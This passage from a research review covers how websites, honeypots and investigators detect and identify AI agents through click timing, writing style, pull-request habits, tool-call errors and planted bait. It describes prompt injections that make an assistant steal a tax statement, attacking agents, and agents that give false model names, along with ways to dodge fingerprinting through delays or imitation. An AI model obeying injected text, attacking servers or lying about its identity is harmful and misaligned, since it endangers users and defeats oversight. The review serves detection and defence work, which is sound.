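Fayolle and colleagues tried a wider range of defences in January and February 2026. They tested 16 agent set-ups, counting the same agent separately when it used a different model, ran in a different place or had a "stealth" setting switched on. These are the results for three commercial products:

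| Product | Scripting tools that got through | Agent set-ups that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Google reCAPTCHA v3 | 3 of 3 | 10 of 16 |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 0 of 3 | 14 of 16 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 3 of 3 | 13 of 16 |

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome (running Sonnet 4.5) got past every defence in the experiment. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the defences may well do worse now. The stealth settings often made detection easier, because they created combinations of browser properties that ordinary browsers don't have.

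Turnstile comes closest to separating scripts from agents, because it stopped the scripts and let most of the agents through. When it showed an unexpected challenge, the scripts had no instructions for handling it, while those agents worked out what to do. As with the redesigned invoice page, adapting is evidence against a stored script, but a programmer who expects the challenge can write a script that handles it. ChatGPT Agent also failed Turnstile, apparently because details in its web requests left the page checking indefinitely.

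Cloudflare's free bot blocking let even the simplest download programs through when Fayolle and colleagues tested it from a university. They report that it acted only on traffic from known data centres. A result that depends on the visitor's IP address is very weak evidence of what is controlling the browser.

All the human visits in the experiment passed every defence, but they came from two of the researchers' own Linux machines. That is far too little evidence to estimate how often these products wrongly block members of the public.

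### Identifying the model behind an agent

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, assume a site already knows that a visitor is an agent, and try to identify which model is choosing its actions. They worry that a malicious site could use this to pick the attack most likely to work on that model.

Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several smaller downloadable ones, each attempted the same 1,050 tasks. Half the tasks were more or less research questions to answer from Wikipedia, and the rest involved finding products on Amazon. All the models used the same harness, Midscene.js, which showed them screenshots and carried out their clicks. A small program on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and their timing, and the researchers calculated 41 features from these records.

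The best classifier's average F1 score ranged from 0.73 to 0.79 across the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Its highest score for a single model was 0.97, for Qwen3.5-27B on one set of Wikipedia questions, and its lowest was 0.45. A model's capability made little difference to how well the classifier identified it. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of one set of questions correctly, and the classifier's F1 score for it was 0.69. UI-TARS, a small model specialised in using screens, answered 3% correctly, and the classifier scored 0.90.

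The most useful features were timings, such as how much the gaps between events varied and how long the agent waited before its first action. Differences in timing might have come from the servers instead of the models, so Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three of the models with two different serving programs. A classifier trained on data from one program still scored about 0.83 on data from the other. They didn't vary the hardware or its location, which could also affect timing.

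Identification requires a fairly long visit. The average F1 score was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions. A site would have little data for identifying an agent that opens a page, clicks twice and leaves.

The fingerprint also depends heavily on circumstances:

| What changed between training and testing | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 to 0.79 |
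| The set of tasks, on the same website | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| The website | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| The harness (six models, where guessing gives about 0.17) | 0.10 to 0.21 |

The classifier's dependence on the harness matters most for an investigator. With those six models, it scored between 0.80 and 0.83 when the harness stayed the same, but did no better than chance when trained on Midscene.js and tested on Browser Use, or the reverse. The pattern is therefore specific to a combination of model and harness. Training on sessions from both harnesses raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81, but a site can do that only for harnesses it already knows.

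The classifier also struggled with unfamiliar models. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of training in turn, then tested whether the classifier could detect that its sessions came from an unfamiliar model. Most AUROC values were above 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and the highest was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, on average the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. A site using such a classifier may therefore confidently misidentify a new model as one from the training data.

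The researchers also tested whether random delays between actions would hide a model's identity. A classifier trained on normal sessions became much less accurate as the delays grew. After retraining on delayed sessions, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agent did, such as where it clicked and how often it used keys like Enter. Retraining took about three seconds once the new sessions were available, while collecting the original sessions had taken about three days.

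### Telling the agent how to browse

In another experiment relevant to who chose the agent's plan, Lugoloobi and colleagues used the Browser Use harness to give four models shopping tasks with a fixed procedure. The agent had to begin with one short search, inspect the results in the order shown, check the product pages against the request, avoid going back unnecessarily, take one action at a time, and stop after putting the best match in the cart. Guessing would have scored about 0.25.

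| Sessions used for training | F1 score with the original prompt | F1 score with the fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Fixed procedure | Not tested | 0.955 |
| Half of each | 0.889 | 0.910 |

The procedure fixed several choices that a model would otherwise make itself, including how to start and when to stop. This changed the traces enough to halve the original classifier's score. But the models still had to word the search, judge the products and decide where to click, and each did so at its own pace. A classifier trained on traces produced under the procedure could identify the models at least as well as before.

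A fingerprint can therefore show which model carried out a plan, but it gives little evidence of who made the plan. It helps test only the first of the three conditions for own planning, that a model produced the actions at run time. In this experiment, the user supplied the procedure. If an attacker had planted the same procedure in a product page and the model had followed it, the clicks would probably have looked much the same.

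A drop like the one from 0.917 to 0.443 might serve as an alarm. If a site knows which model an agent normally uses and its classifier suddenly stops recognising that model, somebody may have given the agent new instructions. The drop proves that the procedure changed the traces, since identical traces would have produced identical scores. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not train a classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but one would probably have worked in this case.

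Using such an alarm to find attacks would be much harder. The site would need examples of the model following the attacker's instructions, or would have to treat every unfamiliar trace as suspicious. Ordinary changes have effects just as large. A different task on the same website lowered the scores by about a quarter to a half, and a new harness reduced them to chance. A user who writes a more detailed request than usual could also set off the alarm.

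Many injected instructions would also be too brief to detect. The planted email in the running example adds only two actions, fetching the tax statement and sending it, which might take a dozen clicks and key presses in a browser. The classifier needed about 100 events to approach its full accuracy. It was also trained to identify the model, and the same model drafts the user's replies and carries out the theft, using the same harness in the same session.

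## What authorship attribution of text and code adds

Agents also send emails, post on forums and submit code with a description of what they changed, and these texts often outlast a website's records of clicks. Stylometry tries to identify who wrote a text from their writing habits instead of the subject. Researchers developed it for people and now use it to identify which language model or agent product wrote something, often with great success. It is much less clear whether writing style can show who decided what the agent would write.

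### Counting small words

Stylometry relies on features that writers rarely think about. Function words such as "the", "of" and "which" are useful because they appear in texts on any subject. Punctuation and layout help too. For code, researchers often use syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program are nested, such as a calculation inside a condition inside a loop. Changing the spacing or renaming a variable doesn't change the tree's shape.

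Suppose the assistant's email with the tax statement included a long covering letter, and an investigator wants to know whether the user or the assistant wrote it. The investigator has earlier letters by both and counts three features (the figures are invented):

| Per 1,000 words | User's average | Assistant's average | Usual variation | Covering letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 60 | 45 | 5 | 47 |
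| "however" | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Semicolons | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The letter's rate for "the" is 13 below the user's average. Dividing by the usual variation of 5 gives a distance of 2.6. The other two distances from the user are 2 and 1.5, so the mean distance is about 2.0. The distances from the assistant are 0.4, 1 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.6. A simple classifier picks the nearer writer, so it would attribute the letter to the assistant. A two-line note would contain too few of these features for the method to work.

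This classifier has a closed list, meaning it always picks one of the candidates. Princeton CITP's *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015) gives the example of a set of programmers suspected of being Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. A closed-list classifier would name one of them even if none of them was Nakamoto.

With an open list, the classifier can also return "none of these", for instance when the smallest average distance is above 1. This helps only if the unlisted author writes differently from everyone on the list. If another company's model wrote the covering letter in a style like the assistant's, the classifier would still attribute it to the assistant, based on the distance of 0.6.

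### Programmers and people in disguise

In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues attributed C and C++ programs to their programmers, using a random forest and features from syntax trees. In a later conference talk, *De-anonymizing Programmers*, Caliskan-Islam reported 94% accuracy in picking the right programmer from a closed list of 1,600.

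However, people can hide their authorship by changing how they write. In *Adversarial stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) published two collections of disguised writing by 57 authors. They studied people who wrote differently from usual, people who imitated another author, and texts that software had translated into another language and back. Attribution methods that were highly accurate on ordinary writing did worse than random guessing when people changed their own style or imitated someone else's.

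### Which model wrote it

A classifier can tell language models apart by their writing, much as it can tell people apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model, and it identified the source of new responses with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

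Much of the signal was in word choice. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words. Claude, for example, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other models. When the researchers kept only the layout, such as headings, bold text and lists, accuracy was 73.1%. The first token of a response (a word or part of one) alone identified the model about half the time, partly because some models often open with particular words, such as "Certainly".

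A classifier that chooses from a closed list of sources can badly mislead when the true source isn't on the list. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the same classifier's training data, it attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT.

Code can also reveal which model wrote it. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, had 20 models write ten programs for each of 250 tasks. Their classifier identified the model with 95.8% accuracy among five candidates, 94.6% among ten and 88.5% among all 20. An earlier paper on C programs, *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), reported about 95% with five candidates. Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks may be lower if programs for the same task appeared in both the training and test data.

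### Pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, submitted with a description and one or more commit messages that summarise the edits. Developers often run an agent on their own computer and submit its work under their own name, so the submitting account doesn't show whether an agent was involved.

Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, analysed 33,580 pull requests from OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code and identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.972. But agents often sign their work with lines such as "Generated with Claude Code". In a second study of the same pull requests, *AgenTag* (2026), Ghaleb removed the signatures, links, standard templates and product names before training the classifier. The F1 score was 0.957 when each agent counted in proportion to its number of pull requests, and 0.840 when all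 five counted equally.

Most of the evidence came from the descriptions, as a comparison on a more balanced sample showed:

| Evidence | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Added code | 0.589 |
| Commit messages | 0.771 |
| Title and description | 0.825 |
| All three kinds of text: title, description and commit messages | 0.890 |
| All text and 41 measurements, such as the number of files changed | 0.909 |
| All of the above and the added code | 0.907 |

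The low score for code seems to contradict Tihanyi and colleagues' results. A likely reason is that their models wrote whole programs from scratch, while an agent editing an existing project must fit its code to what is already there. Ghaleb also used general-purpose code encoders without training them further for this task, and they read only the first 4,000 characters of added code.

The agents' habits were easy to describe. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". The median commit message was about 35 characters for Codex and 231 for Claude Code, excluding Claude Code's signature.

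These findings show that Codex stands out for its short commit messages. Ghaleb's first study had wrongly concluded that it stood out for detailed, multi-line ones. That study's importance scores showed that message length helped to separate the agents, but not which agent wrote more. Signatures added to the confusion, because an automatic line at the end makes a one-line message count as multi-line.

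Removing the signatures and names made little difference to how well the classifier identified most agents. With text alone, the overall F1 score fell from 0.973 to 0.947, but Claude Code's fell from 0.717 to 0.446. The people who built the dataset had found Claude Code's pull requests by looking for its signature, so a classifier that could read the signature was partly relying on the same clue they had used to label the data.

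The habits also change over time. Ghaleb trained a text classifier on the earliest 70% of the pull requests, which spanned about seven months, and tested it on the rest. The score that counts all agents equally fell from 0.805 to 0.749, and Claude Code's was 0.43. When Ghaleb left each agent out of training in turn, the system distinguished the unfamiliar agent's work from that of known agents with an average AUROC of 0.837. Ghaleb recommends using such a result to choose pull requests for review, not to decide who wrote them.

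### How coding agents work through a task

The order in which an agent works can be as distinctive as its prose. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared ten coding agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. A classifier given only patterns of actions identified the agent with 85.7% accuracy, compared with about 11% for guessing. For instance, 60% of Claude 4's transitions between actions were from reading one file to reading another. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were hard to identify, with F1 scores between 0.20 and 0.30.

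Oderinwale's data also include Claude 3.5 in two harnesses. SWE-agent lets the model choose its next action, while Agentless follows a fixed workflow. Oderinwale measured the variety of procedures as entropy, which is zero when every run uses the same procedure. Entropy was 5.56 bits with SWE-agent and 0.00 with Agentless. The classifier identified Agentless almost perfectly.

This is useful evidence for telling a script from an agent's own planning, because the model was the same and the main difference was its freedom to choose the steps. But the evidence covers only the order of the work, and a model in a fixed workflow may still decide what to write in each file.

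Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, wanted to check whether a company that sells access to a model really provides that model. Their system, LIDAR, gives a coding agent three small tasks in two versions each:

| Task | Normal version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in handling blank text | No instruction about testing | The user tells the agent to run a specific test command |
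| Run the tests, then fix a bug | The first test run works normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
| Change how usernames are stored | The tests agree with the instructions | One outdated test contradicts them |

The classifier uses 272 measurements from the six runs, such as whether the agent tested its work after the last edit. In one run of the blank-text task, DeepSeek V4-Pro looked at the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it, and MiniMax M3 checked related code and ran the tests.

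Among 24 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, LIDAR identified the right one 91.4%, 98.9% and 96.3% of the time in three harnesses. The researchers collected separate reference runs for each harness and did not test an unknown harness.

Attribution was considerably harder when samples could come from models not on the list. With 16 models on the list, LIDAR correctly identified 71% to 76% of samples from listed models. It wrongly attributed 12% to 15% of samples from four unlisted models to a listed model.

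### AgentTrace

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies the model behind an agent from its mistakes in tool calls and its attempts to correct them. The motivating case is a provider that secretly replaces an expensive model with a cheaper one.

Language models process text as tokens, and different model families split the same text differently. An auditor using AgentTrace tells the agent to copy an awkward string, such as an identifier with an invisible character in the middle, exactly into a tool call. Some models copy it correctly, but others produce a malformed call, which the tool rejects. The harness then returns the error message, and the model tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

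AgentTrace records the outcome of the first attempt, E, and the sequence of repairs, r₁, r₂ and so on. From earlier test runs, it estimates how probable that record would be for each candidate model M:

P(record | M) = P(E | M) × P(r₁ | E, M) × P(r₂ | r₁, E, M) × …

It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the strings, giving less weight to long repair sequences, and chooses the model with the highest total.

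The six candidates were GPT-4o, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. All except GPT-4o had instructions to claim to be GPT-4o and hide their identity. With 50 test strings, the results were:

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Writing style | 29.6% |
| How predictable each candidate model finds the text | 52.6% |
| Outcome of the first attempt | 66.8% |
| Types of repair, ignoring their order | 77.0% |
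| First outcome and ordered repairs (AgentTrace) | 96.0% |

The first attempt alone can't distinguish the two Llama models from each other, or the two Qwen models, because each pair divides text into tokens the same way. Separating the families perfectly and guessing within each pair would give an accuracy of two-thirds, almost exactly the 66.8% measured. The repairs distinguished the models within each pair. For example, the smaller Llama model often cut the string short and kept failing, while the larger one usually found the correct way to encode the character.

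Accuracy was 65.2% with one string and 92.8% with ten. Accuracy stayed above 94% under three kinds of system instructions, including one that denied the model's identity, and remained high when the researchers made the models' output more random.

These results are impressive, but the test used six old models and included none from outside the candidate list. It also kept the tools, error messages and retry rules the same. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software that tidies up tool calls before checking them could hide some of the differences. After an incident, an investigator would have to send new test strings to the agent, because ordinary tool calls rarely contain strings that awkward. The result would still identify only the model, not whether the agent planned its actions or followed an injected script.

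### Rewriting and imitation

Simple attempts to hide a model's identity have had surprisingly little effect:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Another model paraphrases the responses (Sun and colleagues) | 97.8% | 91.4% |
| Another model translates them into Chinese | 97.8% | 91.8% |
| Another model summarises them | 97.8% | 58.1% |
| Instructions hide the model's identity, in the OpenCode harness (Wang and colleagues) | 100% | 100% |
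| The same, in the mini-swe-agent harness | 97.2% | 91.7% |

The figures for rewritten responses come from classifiers trained on text rewritten the same way. An investigator who didn't know about the rewriting, or had no examples of it, might do much worse. Tihanyi and colleagues' JavaScript results probably have the same limitation. Accuracy was 93% after a program shortened the names in the code, 91% after it removed spacing and comments, and 85% after it scrambled the code and partly restored it.

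Training one model on another's output is a more powerful form of imitation. Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same conversations generated by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Oderinwale found a weaker version of this effect in actions. A model trained on Claude 3.7's coding runs differed from Claude 3.7 about half as much as other pairs of models differed.

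Wang and colleagues hid the models' names in their test but did not try to imitate another model's behaviour. They cite separate work in which a provider could train a weaker model to reproduce a stronger one's fingerprint. Ghaleb warns that a project file telling the agent to write in a plain, human style might be enough to lower accuracy on pull requests, but did not test this.

Language models can also help people disguise their own code. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite programs to hide who wrote them from a random forest classifier. They found it difficult to keep the rewritten programs working, which limits how far such a disguise can go.

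### People mistaken for agents

The false-positive rate matters most to anyone accused of using an agent. Ghaleb trained a classifier to distinguish the five agents' pull requests from 6,403 that the dataset attributed to people. Its F1 score was 0.89 with all the evidence and 0.85 with only the title and description. The score with only the title and description was 0.81 when the training and test pull requests came from different projects, all of which contained work by both people and agents.

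Ghaleb then scored all 6,618 pull requests that the dataset labels as human. A version of the classifier gave 693 of them (10.5%) a probability above 50% of coming from an agent. Not all of these were errors, since about 130 of the 693 contained an explicit sign of an agent, such as a signature. Across all 6,618, at least 334 contained such a sign.

The classifier flagged about 9% of the pull requests outside the 334, or slightly under 1% with the threshold set at a probability of 90%. These figures only roughly indicate the false-positive rate, because some of the remaining developers probably used an agent without leaving a sign. Ghaleb read the 40 highest-scoring pull requests. Fourteen disclosed an agent's help, 16 had only the structured layout typical of agents, which a tidy person could also produce, and ten were inconclusive.

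In the same figures, the classifier gave a probability above 50% to only about 130 of the 334 pull requests with an explicit sign of an agent. It missed the other 60% or so partly because its training data had labelled such cases as human. The developers may also have rewritten some of the text themselves. These mixed cases are the ones in which an investigator would most want help.

The human sample came from popular open-source projects, so a company whose employees use a strict template or write in a second language would need to measure its own false-positive rate.

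### Dictation

An agent that obeys an injected instruction may still write in its own style, just as a secretary may use their own punctuation and layout in a letter whose content someone else dictated. If so, the style will identify the model but not the attacker.

Several experiments suggest that a model's habits survive fairly strict instructions. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to answer in one paragraph of no more than 100 words, attribution accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. When they banned lists, bold text and other formatting, accuracy was 91.4%. LIDAR did slightly better with only the changed versions of its tasks (90.6%) than with only the normal versions (87.9%), although one of the changed versions dictated the test command.

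AgentTrace is an even closer parallel because the auditor dictates the exact characters of the tool call, yet the model's errors and repairs still identify it. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave browser agents a fixed shopping procedure and could still identify them once the classifier had trained on examples of that procedure.

In all these cases, the instructions came from a user or an auditor. None of the experiments compared an agent's style when it obeyed its user with its style when it obeyed an injected instruction. The style would probably change little, since the same model chooses the words either way. A direct test could have an agent send the same document many times, with the request coming from the user in half the runs and from a planted email in the other half. The test would measure how well one classifier identifies the model and how well another tells the two halves apart.

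Some trace of whoever supplied the content may survive, though. In Sun and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment, GPT-4o mini rewrote every response from five models, and the classifier still identified the source model 91.4% of the time. But the classifier had many examples from each model, while an investigator may have only one sentence from an attacker.

Rewriting a text can also give a false impression of its original author. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used classifiers to predict people's characteristics from their writing. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often predicted that the writers were older and had stronger moral concerns.

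The comparison with a secretary no longer works if the attacker supplies finished text for the agent to copy. A sudden change of style might be a useful clue, but users also ask agents to send text that someone else has written. Style can also make a script look like a model. If the LOOP engine replayed an email that a model had written on the first day, the email would have the model's style even though no model ran that morning.

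In the running example, a covering letter in the assistant's usual style would be evidence that the user didn't write it by hand. But the assistant would probably write much the same letter whether it decided to send the tax statement after reading the accountant's remark or obeyed a planted command.

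## Bait that only a language model would take

Anyone who runs a server can plant something on it that a language model would respond to and a script or a person would not, then wait for a response. Xu and Li tried a test of this kind on website visitors. Security researchers use the idea mainly against attackers, on servers called honeypots.

A honeypot is a deliberately vulnerable server that records what its attackers do. It has no legitimate users, so almost any attempt to log in is suspicious. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a hacker who was breaking into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

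### A planted message and a stopwatch

In October 2024, the nonprofit Palisade Research adapted a honeypot to look for AI agents. The honeypot, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), is a server that accepts SSH connections, the usual way to control a remote computer by typing commands. The researchers ran it at ten internet addresses in several countries, gave it domain names that sounded like government systems, and listed it on search engines that hackers use to find targets.

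The researchers planted text addressed to a language model in the login greeting, in the output of common commands and in some of the files. In one message, they ask the reader to enter a made-up command before doing anything else. In another, they ask for the same command followed by the name of the first US president. A script that works through a fixed list of commands won't respond to either message, while a model may follow them and can supply the name. If a visitor answers correctly, the server displays a request to describe the visitor's original purpose, which the researchers hope will reveal the operator's instructions. They left that request until last because requests for instructions had worked less often in their trials than other planted text.

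A person could also read the message and play along, as Palisade concedes in its *LLM Honeypot Explainer*, so the second part of the test is speed. When the researchers timed agents running on GPT-4o, the agents answered planted text about as quickly as ordinary text. Most took less than about 1.5 seconds per command, which is hard for a person who has to read, think and type. Speed alone would not identify an agent, because about 96% of all interactions with the honeypot were that fast, and most of them presumably came from scripts.

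In one early session, the visitor followed the planted text and replied in 1.6 seconds on average. The researchers counted it as a confirmed agent, so the limit they applied must have been slightly above 1.5 seconds. In another early session, the visitor also followed the text but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands. The researchers thought this was probably a person who had happened to comply, though they couldn't rule out a slow agent.

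That judgement would be harder to defend today. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of an attack by Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, on a different decoy. Many of its requests came three to nine seconds apart, so the 1.5-second rule would have classed it as a person. But most of these requests contained a new paragraph of text, which nobody could have typed in that time. A better rule would compare the time between requests with the amount written.

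### Three confirmed agents

| Date | Attempts recorded | Followed the planted text | Also replied quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | Not reported |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | More than 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The first row comes from Reworr and Volkov's paper, the second from the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, and the third from Mittelsteadt and colleagues. In December 2025, there was one confirmed agent for every 5.5 million attempts.

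The 14 sessions may have come from fewer than 14 agents, since they used only seven internet addresses. Six sessions came from two neighbouring addresses in India and four from one address in Thailand. The three confirmed sessions came from Hong Kong, Poland and Singapore.

Agents are so rare here that an ordinary detector would be useless. Even a false-positive rate of one in a million would have produced about 17 false cases by December 2025, more than the whole list of 14. The planted text produces far fewer false alarms from scripts, which have practically no chance of entering an invented command with the right president's name. False alarms would have to come from people, and nobody has measured how often a person passes both parts of the test. The project is also public, so a curious reader could have prepared an answer in advance or sent their own agent to see what would happen. One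 or two such visits would considerably change a total of three.

The total is also a poor estimate of how many attackers use agents. If only one agent in a thousand followed the planted text, three confirmed cases would imply about 3,000 agents. The number of attempts is misleading too, because a script can try repeatedly, and one address made 156,368 attempts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that the honeypot mostly received opportunistic scans of low-value targets, and that it can detect only fully autonomous agents, not people who use AI for part of an attack.

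More than four million further attempts by early 2026 produced no new cases. At the earlier rate, three or four more sessions would have followed the planted text. The lack of new cases could be chance, since several sessions tend to come from the same address, or newer models may have learned to ignore such messages.

### Agents that recognise the message

Pasquini and colleagues tested five current models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a similar planted message. It asked each attacking agent to send the name of its model and harness to an address on the server. In 30 runs, the agents sent a reply to that address 27 times, but never gave their own name. Some replies were empty, and others contained a placeholder or a false name that the message had supplied.

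All the agents described the message as a prompt injection while they were still attacking. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers analysed for suspicion, the agent went on to call the server a honeypot or a trap. The agents kept attacking but warned their operators.

A model that ignores the message altogether looks like a script, so Palisade's count is a lower bound on the agents that reached its server. Several of these agents recognised the message as bait but still used the address, perhaps to find out what it did, and a test that looked only for a response would have detected them. A response therefore shows that a model read the text, but not necessarily that it obeyed.

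Other agents may leave a server once they suspect it is a honeypot. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studies attacking agents that can do this and move on to other targets. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the signs, and 19% of the time without the list. Palisade built its server on open-source honeypot software.

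Deception still seems to work on many models. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from Horizon3.ai, reaches that conclusion from 10,962 decisions by 21 models. It also compares these decisions with those of 47 human professionals. Horizon3.ai sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Planted text can also reveal a model by making it refuse. *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) describes how the company Tracebit placed requests for forbidden material beside stored passwords. Attacking models often stopped when they read these requests. A visitor that stops at that point is probably a model, but Schneier notes that this works only on models that refuse such requests.

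### Bait without a command

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) looked for bait that didn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction. They proposed 15 techniques for misleading, detecting or stopping attacking agents, and only one required a prompt injection. Adding an explicit command to the others usually made them less effective, often because the model noticed the manipulation and refused.

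One technique uses characters that a language model can read but a screen doesn't display. For example, a person sees a link ending in "page_for", while the model reads "page_for_LLM". If a visitor requests the longer address, a model has probably read the link.

A similar trick used a password. A person copied it from a text editor, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B each copied it too. A model counted as detected if its copy differed from the person's. Some characters were much better than others at exposing models, and certain ones consistently exposed all four.

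This experiment didn't include scripts. A script that copied the link exactly would send the invisible characters unchanged, which a server could presumably distinguish from the ordinary letters a model would send. A script that removed unusual characters would look like a person. An agent could also fetch the link with its own script, without the model copying the text.

The 100% success rate that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report is for stopping attacks, not for detecting agents. They used 11 practice machines with deliberate security holes, like those in hacking competitions. PentestGPT, an attack tool running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times without the defence and three times with ten pieces of bait in place. It got into seven machines at least once without the defence, and into none with it. It never got into the other four even without the defence, so they provide little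 evidence that the bait works.

Other tests used attackers who knew about the defence. A single piece of bait worked on an uninformed agent 84% of the time. Adding a warning about the techniques to the agent's instructions reduced this to about 1%, but the agent then also rejected 94% of harmless material, which would leave it with almost nothing to act on. Combining several detectors reduced it to 14%, while rejecting 25% of harmless material. At a 14% success rate, an agent that encountered ten pieces of bait would fall for at least one about 78% of the time, if the encounters were independent. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might be better at telling bait from ordinary files.

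### Questions an attacker has to answer

The decoys in *Say Shibboleth* appear to hold passwords and keys, which a visitor can get only by supplying information. For one decoy, the visitor has to name the model it is running on, as though the connection required it, and then write short texts such as a maintenance log entry. When Pasquini and colleagues compared this required field with planted messages, agents entered their true model name in the field in 14 of 15 runs. In the nine runs that they analysed for suspicion, no agent treated the field as hostile during the attack.

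A larger test covered 15 models and several harnesses. Agents often gave a false name first, usually that of an older model. One run of Grok 4.6 sent 69 different names or spellings. The first name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs, and ignoring a prepared list of common false names raised this to 89%. A classifier that read only the agents' writing identified the right model 36% to 54% of the time, depending on the decoy and on how much the test differed from the training data. Using the name where possible and the classifier otherwise gave an accuracy of 90% to 92%.

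When operators told their agents to give a false name, writing style became a better way to identify the model than the name it gave. In a smaller test with six models, 92% of runs gave the false name, and accuracy based on names fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy based on writing fell only from 81% to 77%. This is further evidence that a model's style persists despite instructions about what to write.

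Another decoy identifies the harness without questioning the agent. One of its probes leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the visitor's software times out or moves on, since harnesses have different time limits. With this and similar probes, the researchers identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

These results are good for identifying an agent, but every visitor in the experiments was an agent, so the study gives no false-positive rate for people or scripts. A person could ask a chatbot to write the log entry, and a script could submit stored text. In the log of Kimi K3's attack, the agent itself reused its earlier answers for a second site and changed little except the site's name.

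A small deployment of the decoy on the internet has recorded real attacks. One came from an agent that the decoy identified as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, though the researchers had tested neither that model nor that harness.

### Whose attack it was

A correct answer to any of these tests supports the first condition for the agent having planned its own actions, that a model produced them at run time. It provides very little evidence about the other two. The operator of the agent in Hong Kong might have given it a detailed list of steps, told it to break into any server with a weak password, or merely asked it to find computing power. In each case, the agent could have entered the made-up command just as quickly.

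The honeypot's message is itself an injected instruction, so an agent that follows it has shown that it obeys instructions from strangers. It might therefore have started the attack because of an earlier message from somebody else.

The operator's instructions would help settle the matter, but the visitor in the fast session never disclosed them, and an agent's account of its instructions could be false. In the larger *Say Shibboleth* test, agents gave at least one false model name in 32% of runs without being told to lie. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that pauses at decision points may indicate a person approving each step. They say that distinguishing agents under human control from those outside it is an unsolved problem.

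### Decoys among an agent's own tools

An operator can also use bait to check whether its own agent has been hijacked. In the running example, the assistant's list of tools might include a fake one for exporting every saved password, which no ordinary task would require. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) presents such a detector, and Rassul and Rashid (2026) combine fake tools with fake credentials and lists of permitted arguments.

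*Beyond Pattern Matching* assumes that no harmless request should lead an agent to the fake tool, so it treats any call to the tool as a confirmed injection, with "one hundred percent precision". But Mittelsteadt and colleagues list three reasons why an organisation's agent might touch a decoy outside its permitted work: an outside attacker has redirected it, an insider has changed its configuration, or it has strayed on its own. A call is a good reason to investigate, and the operator could re-run the agent without the suspect text to see whether it still calls the tool.

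The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because an attacker who wants the tax statement doesn't need the fake tool. The assistant can steal the document with get_file and send_email.

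## Posting rhythms on Moltbook

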